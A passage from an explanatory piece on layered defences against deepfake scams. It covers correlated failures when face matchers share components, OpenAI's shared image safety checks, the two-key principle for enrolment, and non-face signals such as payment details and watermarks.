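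Layers help much less when they share a component. If the platform added a second face matcher that also caught 80% of fakes, and the two failed independently, only 20 of the presenter's fakes would get past both instead of 100. If both used the same model on the same frames, the second would miss the same 100. Even with different names and thresholds, the two matchers could fail together, because a profile view or a makeup filter would distort the template for both. Different recognition models that share a face detector also both miss any face the detector misses.

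OpenAI uses one safety model to check both the pictures a user supplies and the finished image, so a kind of image that the model misjudges may pass both times. A separate check on the request runs before either of these, which reduces the risk.

Saltzer and Schroeder recommended minimising the mechanism that all users depend on and, where feasible, requiring two keys held by different people or programs. For a generator, the keys could be a face scan and a confirmation sent to an account the person controlled before enrolling. An impostor with a good deepfake would pass the scan but not receive the confirmation.

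On a video platform, the second layer should rely on something other than the face. The advertiser's payment details, the cloned voice, the text on the screen and the age of the account can all reveal a scam when the face is blurred. Google and OpenAI also embed invisible watermarks in generated images or videos, so a platform can identify these as AI-made without recognising anybody. A scammer who uses an open model can avoid the watermark, but the platform could still check the payment details.
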